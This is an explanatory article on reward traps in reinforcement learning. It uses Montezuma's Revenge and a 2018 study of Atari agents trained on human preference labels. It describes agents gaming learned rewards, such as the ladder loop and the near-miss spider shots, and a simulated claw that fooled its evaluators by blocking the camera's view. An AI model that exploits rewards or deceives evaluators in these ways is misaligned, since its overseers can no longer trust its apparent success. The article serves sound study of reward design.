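# Reward traps: how rewarding a useful-looking behaviour can keep a reinforcement learning agent from its task

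## What a reward trap is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. An agent may finish a hard task too rarely to learn from finishing it, so trainers often also reward behaviour that looks like progress. A reward trap occurs when the agent can collect more reward by repeating that behaviour than by finishing the task. A 2018 study of Atari video games, in which people judged some of the agents' play, reported such traps. The first room of one of those games, Montezuma's Revenge, is simple enough to show how a trap arises.

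### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player moves an explorer through a labyrinth of rooms, 24 to a level, collecting keys and treasure. The first room has a locked door in each upper corner and a key on the left. The explorer starts near the doors and has to take a long route to the key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the full sequence of moves: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and take the key. Touching the skull or walking off a platform kills the explorer. Once he has the key, he must go back the way he came and open one of the doors.

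*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agent earns 100 points for getting the key and 300 for opening a door. It earns nothing for climbing the ladders, using the rope or jumping over the skull. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits the approach to the key into seven instructions, and an agent that follows all seven correctly still has a score of zero.

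An untrained agent presses buttons at random. The agent in Hosu and Rebedea's *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) must choose among 18 actions every four frames. To reach the key, it has to get through every stage of the route in one life. Salimans and Chen's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) therefore writes the probability of getting the key as a product of five probabilities: getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull and up the third ladder. An agent with a one in ten chance at each stage would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts on average.

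Salimans and Chen put the rate for purely random play at about one reward in half a million steps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives a similar figure of one key every few hundred thousand steps, and says a random agent leaves the room only once every few million. Successes this rare give a learning algorithm little to learn from. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports that A3C, a standard algorithm of the time, ran for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames with its score stuck at zero.

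Agents trained with better methods have since got past this room. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes how a curiosity bonus raised an agent's performance on the game above the human average for the first time. Researchers still use the game as a test, as in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

Human players find the game much easier. Hosu and Rebedea point out that they recognise ladders, monsters, keys and doors from ordinary life. On a ladder they press only "up" and "down", without being taught. Someone watching an agent play has the same knowledge. When she sees the explorer on the last ladder, with the key near the top, she knows that he is closer to scoring than he was on the floor. The score is still zero, and it will stay at zero in nearly every attempt. If she has a button that means "good", this is the obvious time to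 press it.

### Reward, return and value

A *state* is the situation at one moment, including how high the explorer stands on the ladder, where the skull is, and whether he holds the key. An *action* is one input to the game, such as "up". A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives every action a probability in every state, so halfway up the ladder an agent might press "up" nine times in ten. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. If the game's points serve as the reward, the agent receives 0 for each rung of the ladder and 100 for the key.

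The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come. Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward for the next action, $R_2$ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The *value* of a state is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows its policy. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines the related *action value*, which is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

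As the explorer climbs the ladder towards the key, the value of his state rises with every rung, even though the reward on each rung is zero. This example uses γ = 0.99, the setting that Kulkarni and colleagues used, and a policy that always climbs straight to the key, and it ignores everything that happens after the key. If the explorer will take the key with his twentieth action from now, his current state has a value of 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 83. The value is about 91 when he is ten actions from the key and 100 when he is one action away. When a person sees the explorer "making progress", she is roughly seeing this rise in value.

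The *true reward* measures what the task requires, and the *proxy reward* is the reward the agent trains on. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents without direct access to the game's score, then used that score as the true reward when measuring the results. This convention is not always safe. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what human players would consider the main goal.

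*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. In one experiment in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching places in the first room that they had picked by hand. The agent then left the room consistently, with a mean score of 400, while the baseline had learned nothing from the game's points alone. Shaping can make an otherwise intractable task learnable, but it also replaces the true objective with a proxy, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which learning systems surprised the people who built them.

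### How people supply the reward

The researchers in that experiment wrote their shaping rewards into the program. A person can also supply reward by judging what the agent does, either while it acts or afterwards from recordings.

In live feedback, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. TAMER, a system that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed, learns from such signals to predict what the trainer will approve of. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) points out that an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so using a person's feedback directly as the reward throughout would take far too much of the trainer's time.

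The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* needs much less from the person. She watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. This judgement is called a *preference label*. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns from many labels to predict a reward for each moment of play, and the agent trains on the predicted rewards. The contractors who labelled the clips took three to five seconds per pair on average, and their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

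A label only ranks two clips, while the agent needs a number at every step. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Add up the rewards that the reward model predicts over the first clip and call the total $R_1$; do the same for the second clip and call it $R_2$. (These are totals for whole clips, not the single-step rewards of the earlier formula.) The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

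$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives a probability of about 0.73. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the odds of a game depend only on the difference between the two players' ratings.

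Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave more probable. If the person chose the first clip, the adjustment widens the gap only a little, because the model already assigned that choice a probability of 73%. If she chose the second clip, which the model assigned only 27%, the adjustment narrows the gap and is nearly three times as strong.

Now suppose the first clip shows the explorer climbing the last ladder and the second shows him standing on the floor, and he doesn't reach the key in either. If a person picks the climb, the predicted reward rises for frames in which the explorer climbs, and the agent will collect that reward whenever similar frames appear again. Picking the climb therefore has much the same effect as pressing the "good" button.

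### Three conditions

A reward trap is a side behaviour that meets three conditions:

1. A person chose to reward it, whether by writing a rule, by signalling approval or by preferring clips that show it.
2. The agent can repeat it.
3. Repeating it earns more proxy reward in total than finishing the task does.

Climbing the last ladder can meet all three. If going up earns a reward and coming down carries no penalty, the explorer can keep collecting the reward by going up and down for as long as the game allows. Whether this yields a higher return than taking the key depends on the sizes of the rewards, the length of the loop and the discount factor. Ibarz and colleagues called such traps "reward pits". Their annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and the agents ended up repeating the same behaviour without making progress.

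These conditions exclude rewards that come from a programming error. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports such a bug in another room of Montezuma's Revenge. If the explorer jumps from a rope and touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, though he hasn't opened a door. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. An agent caught in this loop behaves much like one caught in a reward trap, but nobody intended the points as encouragement. A programmer can fix the bug without considering what the reward was meant to encourage.

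Whether the agent can repeat a behaviour depends on the environment as much as on the reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a designer who rewards a player for collecting items along a path. This encourages the player to follow the path, but if the items come back, the player can instead stay and collect them again. This is easy to overlook. Salimans and Chen did not know that a key in Montezuma's Revenge reappears until they watched their trained agent exploit it.

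The comparison with finishing matters because many agents get stuck for a time and then move on. In *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent once found a reward at a dead end and kept getting stuck in that part of the room for a few episodes. If finishing earns more reward than the loop, further learning should eventually get the agent out. In a reward trap, the loop earns more proxy reward than finishing, so further learning makes the problem worse.

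This also separates a trapped agent from one that has never discovered the goal, though the two can have the same score. The A3C agent that stayed at zero for 200 million frames had no rewarded alternative to the key. Its rewards were too rare to learn from, and Hosu and Rebedea add that the game does not penalise an agent for standing still. Such an agent needs help finding the reward. Salimans and Chen helped theirs by starting it right in front of the key and moving the starting point back step by step as it learned. A trapped agent might have taken the key many times and still go back to the ladder, because the ladder earns it more reward. Anyone with access to the proxy reward can usually tell the two apart, because the proxy reward rises while the score stays flat if the agent is trapped, and neither rises if the agent has found no reward. The failures can overlap, since an agent occupied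 with the ladder has fewer chances to find the key.

Reward traps also differ from cases in which an agent's behaviour deceives the evaluator. The standard example, which Dharna and colleagues retell, comes from the 2017 work on preference labels. A simulated robotic claw had to grasp an object, and people judged whether it had done so from a screen that showed the scene from a single viewpoint. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, which made the evaluators think it had grasped the object when it hadn't. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

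The person who rewards the climb is right that the explorer is on the ladder and that the ladder leads to the key, so a better view would not help her. If she makes a mistake, it is about what the agent will do once it is rewarded for climbing.

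## The Atari experiments in which human feedback trapped the agent

Ibarz and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, presented their study at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. They trained agents on nine Atari games from preference labels. In some runs a person judged the clips, but in most runs a program did so by looking up which clip had earned more points in the game. The program's labels, called *synthetic labels*, make a useful comparison because they contain no opinion about which behaviour looks promising. If an agent does worse with a person's labels than with synthetic ones, the person's judgements are the first thing to suspect. Agents did clearly worse with a person's labels in three of the nine games.

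### Earlier results with human labels

A year before, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had given some reason to expect the opposite. The researchers trained agents on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human labels per game and no recordings of expert play. In most games, the human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suspected that the human labels did worse because contractors made mistakes, contractors who shared a run disagreed, and uneven labelling rates left too many labels covering a narrow stretch of play. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of blocks, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level. Clips of one or two seconds from that game can be hard to understand.

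In the racing game Enduro, human feedback helped the agent. The player has to pass other cars, which an agent that steers at random hardly ever does. A3C therefore learned little from the game's own points, and agents trained on synthetic labels had the same difficulty. The contractors, however, shaped the reward by tending to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed A3C trained on the real points. Ibarz and colleagues therefore hope that a person can encourage the agent to explore in promising ways in games where exploration is hard.

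In one variant of the 2017 experiments, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and its volleys repeated the same sequence of events endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

### The training loop

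Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to address two weaknesses of learning from preferences alone. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so a person can't convey much by comparing them. Each label also carries very little information, and the researchers estimated that a person provides only a few hundred bits per hour. An expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, playing between three and nine rounds of each game. The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge averaged 33,220 points.

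Training then went as follows:

1. The agent learned to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It played by itself. The researchers drew clips at random from this play, each 25 agent steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and an annotator labelled 500 pairs.
3. The reward model trained on those labels, and the agent went through the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
4. The agent played for 100,000 steps and learned from the predicted rewards, while the reward model stayed fixed.
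5. The annotator labelled new pairs of clips from the agent's play, and the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far.
6. The researchers repeated steps 4 and 5 until the agent had taken 50 million steps.

An agent step lasts four frames of the game, so 50 million steps come to about 39 days of continuous play. In the full schedule, the annotator gave 6,800 labels at a rate that fell as training went on. The labelled clips contain at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. The full schedule takes a person about nine hours at 750 labels an hour, the rate the researchers used in their estimates. They also tried schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels.

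Apart from the demonstrations, the agent had no information about its task. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and did not signal to the agent when it lost a life or a game ended. The reward model took four successive frames as input and produced one number. The agent's learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), estimates action values. It kept the expert demonstrations in memory for the whole run, even when the agent got trapped in Montezuma's Revenge, and one term in its training pushed the value of the expert's action above the values of the alternatives.

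In some runs the researchers also generated labels automatically by pairing each of the agent's early clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as the better one. The table gives average scores for the agents that had both these automatic labels and the full schedule of synthetic labels. For comparison, it includes the tester's average and the score of the same learning algorithm trained directly on the game's points.

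| Game | Expert tester | Agent with synthetic labels | Agent with the game's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

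With labels computed from the score, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge achieved about two thirds of what the algorithm did with the score itself, largely because of the demonstrations. Agents that had preference labels but no demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or in Private Eye, a detective game. Adding preference labels usually improved on imitation, but in Private Eye they made performance much worse unless they included the automatic ones.

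### Human labels against synthetic labels

The human annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. As in the 2017 experiments, they were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips. They labelled clips from agents that had demonstrations but no automatic labels, using both the full schedule of 6,800 labels and the half schedule of 3,400.

Human labels beat the synthetic ones only in Beamrider, a game about shooting enemy ships. Ibarz and colleagues think the annotators probably shaped the reward helpfully there. In most games the two kinds of label gave similar results, but the human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

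These comparisons rest on very few runs. For each game, the researchers had one run with the full set of human labels and three with synthetic labels. One run is weak evidence in a game like Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks. Scores in Breakout varied widely and depended heavily on whether the agent happened to discover that it could tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it.

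The human labels also arrived more slowly than the synthetic ones. The program labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps, while the contractors did so about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds of training. An agent with human labels could therefore exploit a mistaken reward for more than a million steps before anyone could mark the behaviour down. This delay might have lowered its score even if the contractors had judged every pair as the program would have. The number of labels also mattered in Pong, where the agent needed very few synthetic labels but improved significantly when the human labels increased from 3,400 to 6,800.

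The researchers also compared the reward models' predictions with the game score. For stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, they added up the predicted reward and plotted it against the points the agent had actually earned. If the reward model matches the score, the dots fall on a straight line. The reward models trained on human labels did not match the score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the same games in which the agents had done badly. In Q\*bert, the reward model missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern.

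Both kinds of label produced a good match in Enduro. Points accumulate continuously, in proportion to the car's speed, so a person who rewards the car for catching up with the next one is rewarding nearly the same behaviour that earns points. This may be why the contractors' shaping did no harm there.

These plots come from the same single runs, but they make bad luck a less likely explanation. An agent can score badly because it learned badly from a good reward model. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low score: the reward model fits its labels poorly, the agent fails to maximise the predicted reward, the annotator makes mistakes, or the annotator wants something other than points. The first two can also affect runs with synthetic labels. The reward models trained on synthetic labels mostly matched the score, so the researchers ruled out a general failure to fit the labels.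 That leaves annotators' mistakes and different aims to explain why the human-trained reward models were worse.

Synthetic labels, which involve no person's opinion, are not a perfect standard either. Because a label only ranks two clips, a choice between 10 points and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that should pick up divers and bring them to the surface, but the agents never learned to resurface. The labels did not show how much more the divers were worth than shooting enemies, and the extra shooting time the agents gained by staying down outweighed the researchers' small penalty for the end of a game. The agents therefore kept collecting the minor reward for shooting and missed the larger one for rescuing divers.

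### What the annotators rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues analysed the human labels and traced the "reward pits" to the annotator's preference for exploration in particular directions. They had thought such preferences might help in the games that require exploration.

The contractors' method of labelling suggests how a preference for walking towards the ladder could come to dominate the labels. A 1.7-second clip from Montezuma's Revenge rarely shows the explorer taking a key or opening a door. When neither clip in a pair contains any points, the synthetic label is a tie, and a high proportion of the synthetic labels in this game and Private Eye were ties. Contractors could also call a tie, but the instructions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* told them to choose the clip "in which better things happen". To a contractor who knows where the ladder leads, walking towards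 it looks better than standing still. Each time she chooses the clip with the walking, she adds a preference that a synthetic set would lack. Because scoreless pairs are so common, these preferences can easily outnumber the labels related to the key.

The published evidence for reward pits is thin. The authors don't count the labels that favoured exploration, describe a particular loop or name the game it occurred in. They chose Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore, but only Montezuma's Revenge is on their list of games where human labels did clearly worse. Some of the damage there had causes other than reward pits.

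One was that the annotators punished death. Losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge costs no points, but the contractors marked down clips in which the explorer died, and the result was a passive agent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the key is worth 1 and a death costs 0.5, and that one attempt in four succeeds while the rest end in death. The average attempt then brings

$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 0.5 = -0.125$$

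An explorer who stands still gets 0, so the agent does better by not trying. Without the penalty, an attempt would bring 0.25 on average and be worth making. The contractors may have been following their instructions, since the 2017 version says that a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad". The synthetic labels also included a penalty for the end of a game in every game except Pong. The passive agent was not in a reward trap as the term is used here, because it was avoiding a punished behaviour rather than repeating a rewarded one.

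In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. When the player misses, the game puts a new ball into play, and the first hit after a restart is easy. Sometimes that easy hit brought more predicted reward than keeping the ball in play, so the agent could gain predicted reward by dropping the ball on purpose, even though in Pong this gives the opponent a point. This example fits the definition of a reward trap better than anything else in the human-label results, because the agent could repeat the rewarded contact again and again. It also involves no exploration, since the paddle is always close to where it needs to be.

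This preference may not have come entirely from the contractors. The 2017 guidance for Breakout begins with "hit the ball with the paddle" and only then mentions breaking the blocks. If the contractors in 2018 received the same guidance, they already had written instructions to reward contact. The guidance for Pong mentions only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from passing one's own. In that game the contractors would have had to think of rewarding contact themselves, which is a natural idea, since a player who keeps hitting the ball does not lose.

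### Mistakes in the labels

The contractors also made ordinary mistakes, which are another possible explanation for the poor results. Ibarz and colleagues put the error rate in the human-labelled experiments at 5–10%. To test the effect of such errors, they trained agents on synthetic labels with errors added at various rates. As in the human-labelled experiments, they used the full schedule and no automatic labels. Errors of 5–10% made little difference in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

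Montezuma's Revenge was probably so sensitive to labelling errors because points are rare in it. If 5% of the 6,800 pairs contain a clip in which the explorer scores, the reward model has 340 labels from which to learn what earns points. If the annotator errs on 5% of all pairs, there are also 340 wrong labels, most of them on pairs in which no points were scored. In Pong or Beamrider, where points come often, the same number of errors would be small compared with the number of informative labels.

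The researchers had made some allowance for mistakes. In training the reward model, they assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time:

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

Here $\hat P$ is the probability of the annotator's choice according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\hat P_e$ is the adjusted probability used in training. The adjusted probability never goes above 95%, however large the gap between two clips, so a single surprising label can't cause a huge correction. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the allowance for random answers corresponds to an error rate of about 5%, which is at the bottom of the range that the researchers observed.

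Label errors therefore explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, as the authors say. They explain much less in Pong and Breakout, where the human-trained reward models were also very inaccurate. Random mistakes are also unlikely to produce a reward pit by themselves. Some favour the clip with the climb and others the clip without it, so they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But a contractor who consistently prefers the climb keeps raising its predicted reward.

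The two explanations are harder to separate in the data because the paper doesn't explain how mistakes were identified. If a label counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the game's score, then a contractor who deliberately chose the more promising of two scoreless clips would have raised the error rate. Some of the 5–10% could then come from the same preferences that created the reward pits.

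### Training on a frozen reward model

In a separate experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from a successful run, froze it so that it received no more labels, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward models had kept learning alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. At some point in training, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

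The researchers published videos of these failures. Krakovna (2018) started a public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, of cases in which a system satisfies its stated objective but not the purpose behind it. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has an entry for each of the three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model gave reward too early, for a movement that looked as if it would get the key but didn't. In Hero, it rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider, and in Private Eye, it rewarded movements that seemed about to capture a suspect.

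Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, explained the Hero case in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The agent stood close to the spider and began to shoot, then turned round so that the shot went the other way. The reward model predicted the reward for a hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could do it again.

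All three cases involve a reward that comes slightly too soon. Ibarz and colleagues note that their reward models matched the score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and that an agent can exploit this in games where the exact timing of a reward matters. Labels don't determine the reward's exact timing because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, they depend only on a clip's total reward. For example, if the explorer in a clip waits on the top rung for five steps and then grabs the key, one reward model might predict 1 for the step on which he takes the key and 0 for the rest. Another might predict 0.2 for each of the five steps on the top rung and 0 for the key. Both totals are 1, so both models fit the labels for this clip equally well.

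The difference matters greatly to the agent, because under the second reward model an explorer who stays on the top rung for 100 steps collects 20, and taking the key adds nothing. Only a clip in which he stands on the top rung throughout and never takes the key can expose the error. The second reward model gives this clip a total of 5, and so a probability of over 99% of being preferred to a clip with a total of 0. The synthetic label would be a tie, because neither clip contains points, so the reward model would receive a strong correction. But such a clip only comes up for labelling once an agent has begun to linger on the top rung. The agent in the original run may seldom have done so, and labelling has ended by the time a new agent does.

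In the ordinary training loop, the annotator keeps seeing what the agent currently does, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Even with continuing labels, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. These Atari runs can't show how far live feedback protects against traps in general.

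The frozen reward models probably came from runs with synthetic labels, though the paper does not state this outright. It describes freezing the reward model from "the best seed", meaning the best of several runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. With human labels there was only one full-schedule run per game, so there was no best run to choose.

### The agent on the ladder

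The best-known image of a trapped agent from this study shows the explorer at the top of a ladder. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) reproduce it in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with the caption "Stuck at the top rung of a ladder in Montezuma's revenge", and report that the agent stays there indefinitely. They take it as an example of treating a means as an end. The image and the remark about reward pits are not enough to establish that a contractor had favoured the climbing.

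The sources don't establish that. Marklund and colleagues refer only to "learned reward functions" and don't say whether the labels came from people or from the score. The 2018 paper doesn't mention a ladder, but it links to its videos where it discusses frozen reward models, and the descriptions of those videos fit that account well. The last climb before the first key is up a ladder, so an agent that exploits an early reward for seeming to reach the key could well end up on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also describe the agent in Private Eye moving left and right below a suspect's window and sometimes jumping up and missing him, which resembles the near-capture in the Private Eye video from the frozen experiment.

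The ladder recording therefore most likely comes from the frozen reward model experiment, and its reward model most likely learned from synthetic labels, though neither is certain. If both are right, the labels reflected only points, and the reward model learned to reward reaching the top rung because the key so often came just after it. The explorer's loop would look the same as in a reward trap, but it would not meet the first of the three conditions, because no person chose to reward climbing.

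Marklund and colleagues treat the reward for almost catching the suspect in Private Eye as a separate problem from rewarding a state for what it will lead to. According to the video descriptions, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge was earning reward for almost taking the key, so the picture seems to illustrate the same problem as Private Eye. The recording can illustrate how an agent gets stuck next to its goal, but it can't serve as evidence that human feedback caused this until someone identifies the labels behind it.

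## Why a repeatable reward can beat the goal

A bonus for climbing a ladder can be tiny next to the reward for the key and still bring the agent more in total. Suppose the explorer stands on the top rung of a ladder. The key is 20 steps away, it is worth 10, and taking it ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward earned *n* steps from now counts for 0.99ⁿ of its size. (The earlier formula for the return discounts each reward by one step less. That would raise every total in this example by 1% and change none of the comparisons.) From the top rung, the key is worth

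$$10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.18$$

A trainer who wants the explorer to climb now adds a bonus *b* each time he reaches the top rung. He can step down and climb up again, which takes two steps and earns him *b* once more. If he does this forever, the bonuses are worth

$$b\,(0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + 0.99^6 + \dots) = b \times \frac{0.99^2}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 49.3\,b$$

The loop is worth more than the key when 49.3*b* exceeds 8.18, or when *b* exceeds about 0.166. This threshold is less than 2% of the reward for the key.

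If the trainer instead gives a reward of *b* for every step the explorer spends on the top rung, the explorer doesn't even need to move. Standing there forever is worth 99*b*, which is worth more than the key once *b* exceeds about 0.083.

The threshold for climbing is so low because the explorer can earn another bonus and still get the key two steps later. The delay reduces the key's current value of 8.18 by about 2%, or 0.163. One more climb brings a bonus worth 0.98*b* today, which exceeds 0.163 when *b* is above the same threshold of 0.166. After the climb he is back on the top rung, 20 steps from the key, and faces the same comparison, so he never does better by leaving.

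### What moves the threshold

The table shows how large the bonus must be for the loop to win when one feature of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Bonus for each climb | Bonus for each step on the rung |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.083 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 0.387 | 0.189 |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Key 5 steps away | 0.193 | 0.096 |
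| Key 100 steps away | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Game stops after 100 steps | 0.262 | 0.130 |
| Play continues after the key | 0.502 | 0.250 |

Trainers choose a high discount factor so that distant goals still count, but it also makes a long run of small bonuses count. At a discount factor of 0.999, climbing endlessly is worth about 499 bonuses, and a bonus of 0.020 is enough to keep the explorer climbing. Lowering the discount factor raises the smallest bonus that traps the explorer, but only down to about 0.95. Below that, the key loses value faster than the loop does, and at 0.8 the key is worth only 0.12 from the top rung.

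The farther the agent is from the goal, the smaller a repeatable reward needs to be to beat it. With a discount factor of 0.99, every 69 extra steps halve this threshold. A trainer who rewards early progress therefore has less room for error than one who rewards the last few steps.

A time limit weakens the loop by capping the number of bonuses. If the game stops after 100 steps, the explorer can climb at most 50 times, and the threshold rises to 0.262, assuming he must either leave at once or climb until the end. An agent that can see the clock does best to climb until 20 steps remain and then fetch the key, for any bonus between 0.166 and 0.912.

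The result also depends on the episode ending when the explorer takes the key, because he then loses all later bonuses. If play continues and he can be back on the top rung 20 steps after taking the key, he misses only the bonuses from the 40-step round trip, so he will fetch the key unless the bonus exceeds 0.502. Play continues in Montezuma's Revenge, so an explorer could take the key and return to the ladder without opening a door.

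### Positive cycles

A *positive cycle* is a sequence of states that returns to its start with a net gain in proxy reward. The ladder has one because the trainer rewards going up and gives no penalty for coming down. The same can happen wherever an agent is rewarded for a change it can undo without penalty. A simulated bicycle and a racing boat are older examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models with rewards, warns of this problem in agents that fill in web forms. If the model is rewarded just for filling a field, it learns to fill fields repeatedly and never completes the task.

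A one-time bonus can't accumulate in this way. It can still change which route is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, but bonuses given at every step are more dangerous because they can favour delaying the end of the episode.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how a positive cycle affects learning. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. It saw only a small patch around itself, and an episode lasted at most 324 steps. Reaching the goal earned slightly less than 1, depending on how long the agent took. In one condition, the researchers added a bonus for every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. They scaled the bonus so that covering the whole starting distance earned 1.

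On any route that returns to its starting point, the agent moves towards the goal as far as it moves away from it. The agent gets a bonus for moving closer and no penalty for moving away, so every such route earns some reward unless the distance to the goal never changes. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice, and earns up to 0.118 per round trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever gives a total discounted reward of up to about 2.0.

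None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned to reach the goal. In episodes that ran out of time, the agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses. Moving between two cells for 324 steps would have given about 6.4, so they must have found longer routes that gave more. A bonus total of 11, if spread evenly over 324 steps, has a discounted value of about 3.3. A direct run to the goal gives less than 2, including the task reward and about 1 in bonuses. By this estimate the agents were in a reward trap, since they collected more reward by circling than they could have by reaching the goal.

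### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe to add whatever the environment. The trainer attaches a score Φ(*s*), called the *potential*, to every state *s*. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s′*, it receives the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original reward. The bonus is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted by one step. Their theorem, which Bahrpeyma (2026) restates in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, guarantees that such a bonus leaves the set of *optimal policies* unchanged. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected return.

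The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode. For three steps through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$, the discounted total is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big)$$

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(*s*₂). Every potential in the middle cancels, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After *T* steps, only the two ends remain:

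$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode ends, the trainer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If it never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term, provided that the potential stays within fixed bounds. Either way the total is −Φ(*s*₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

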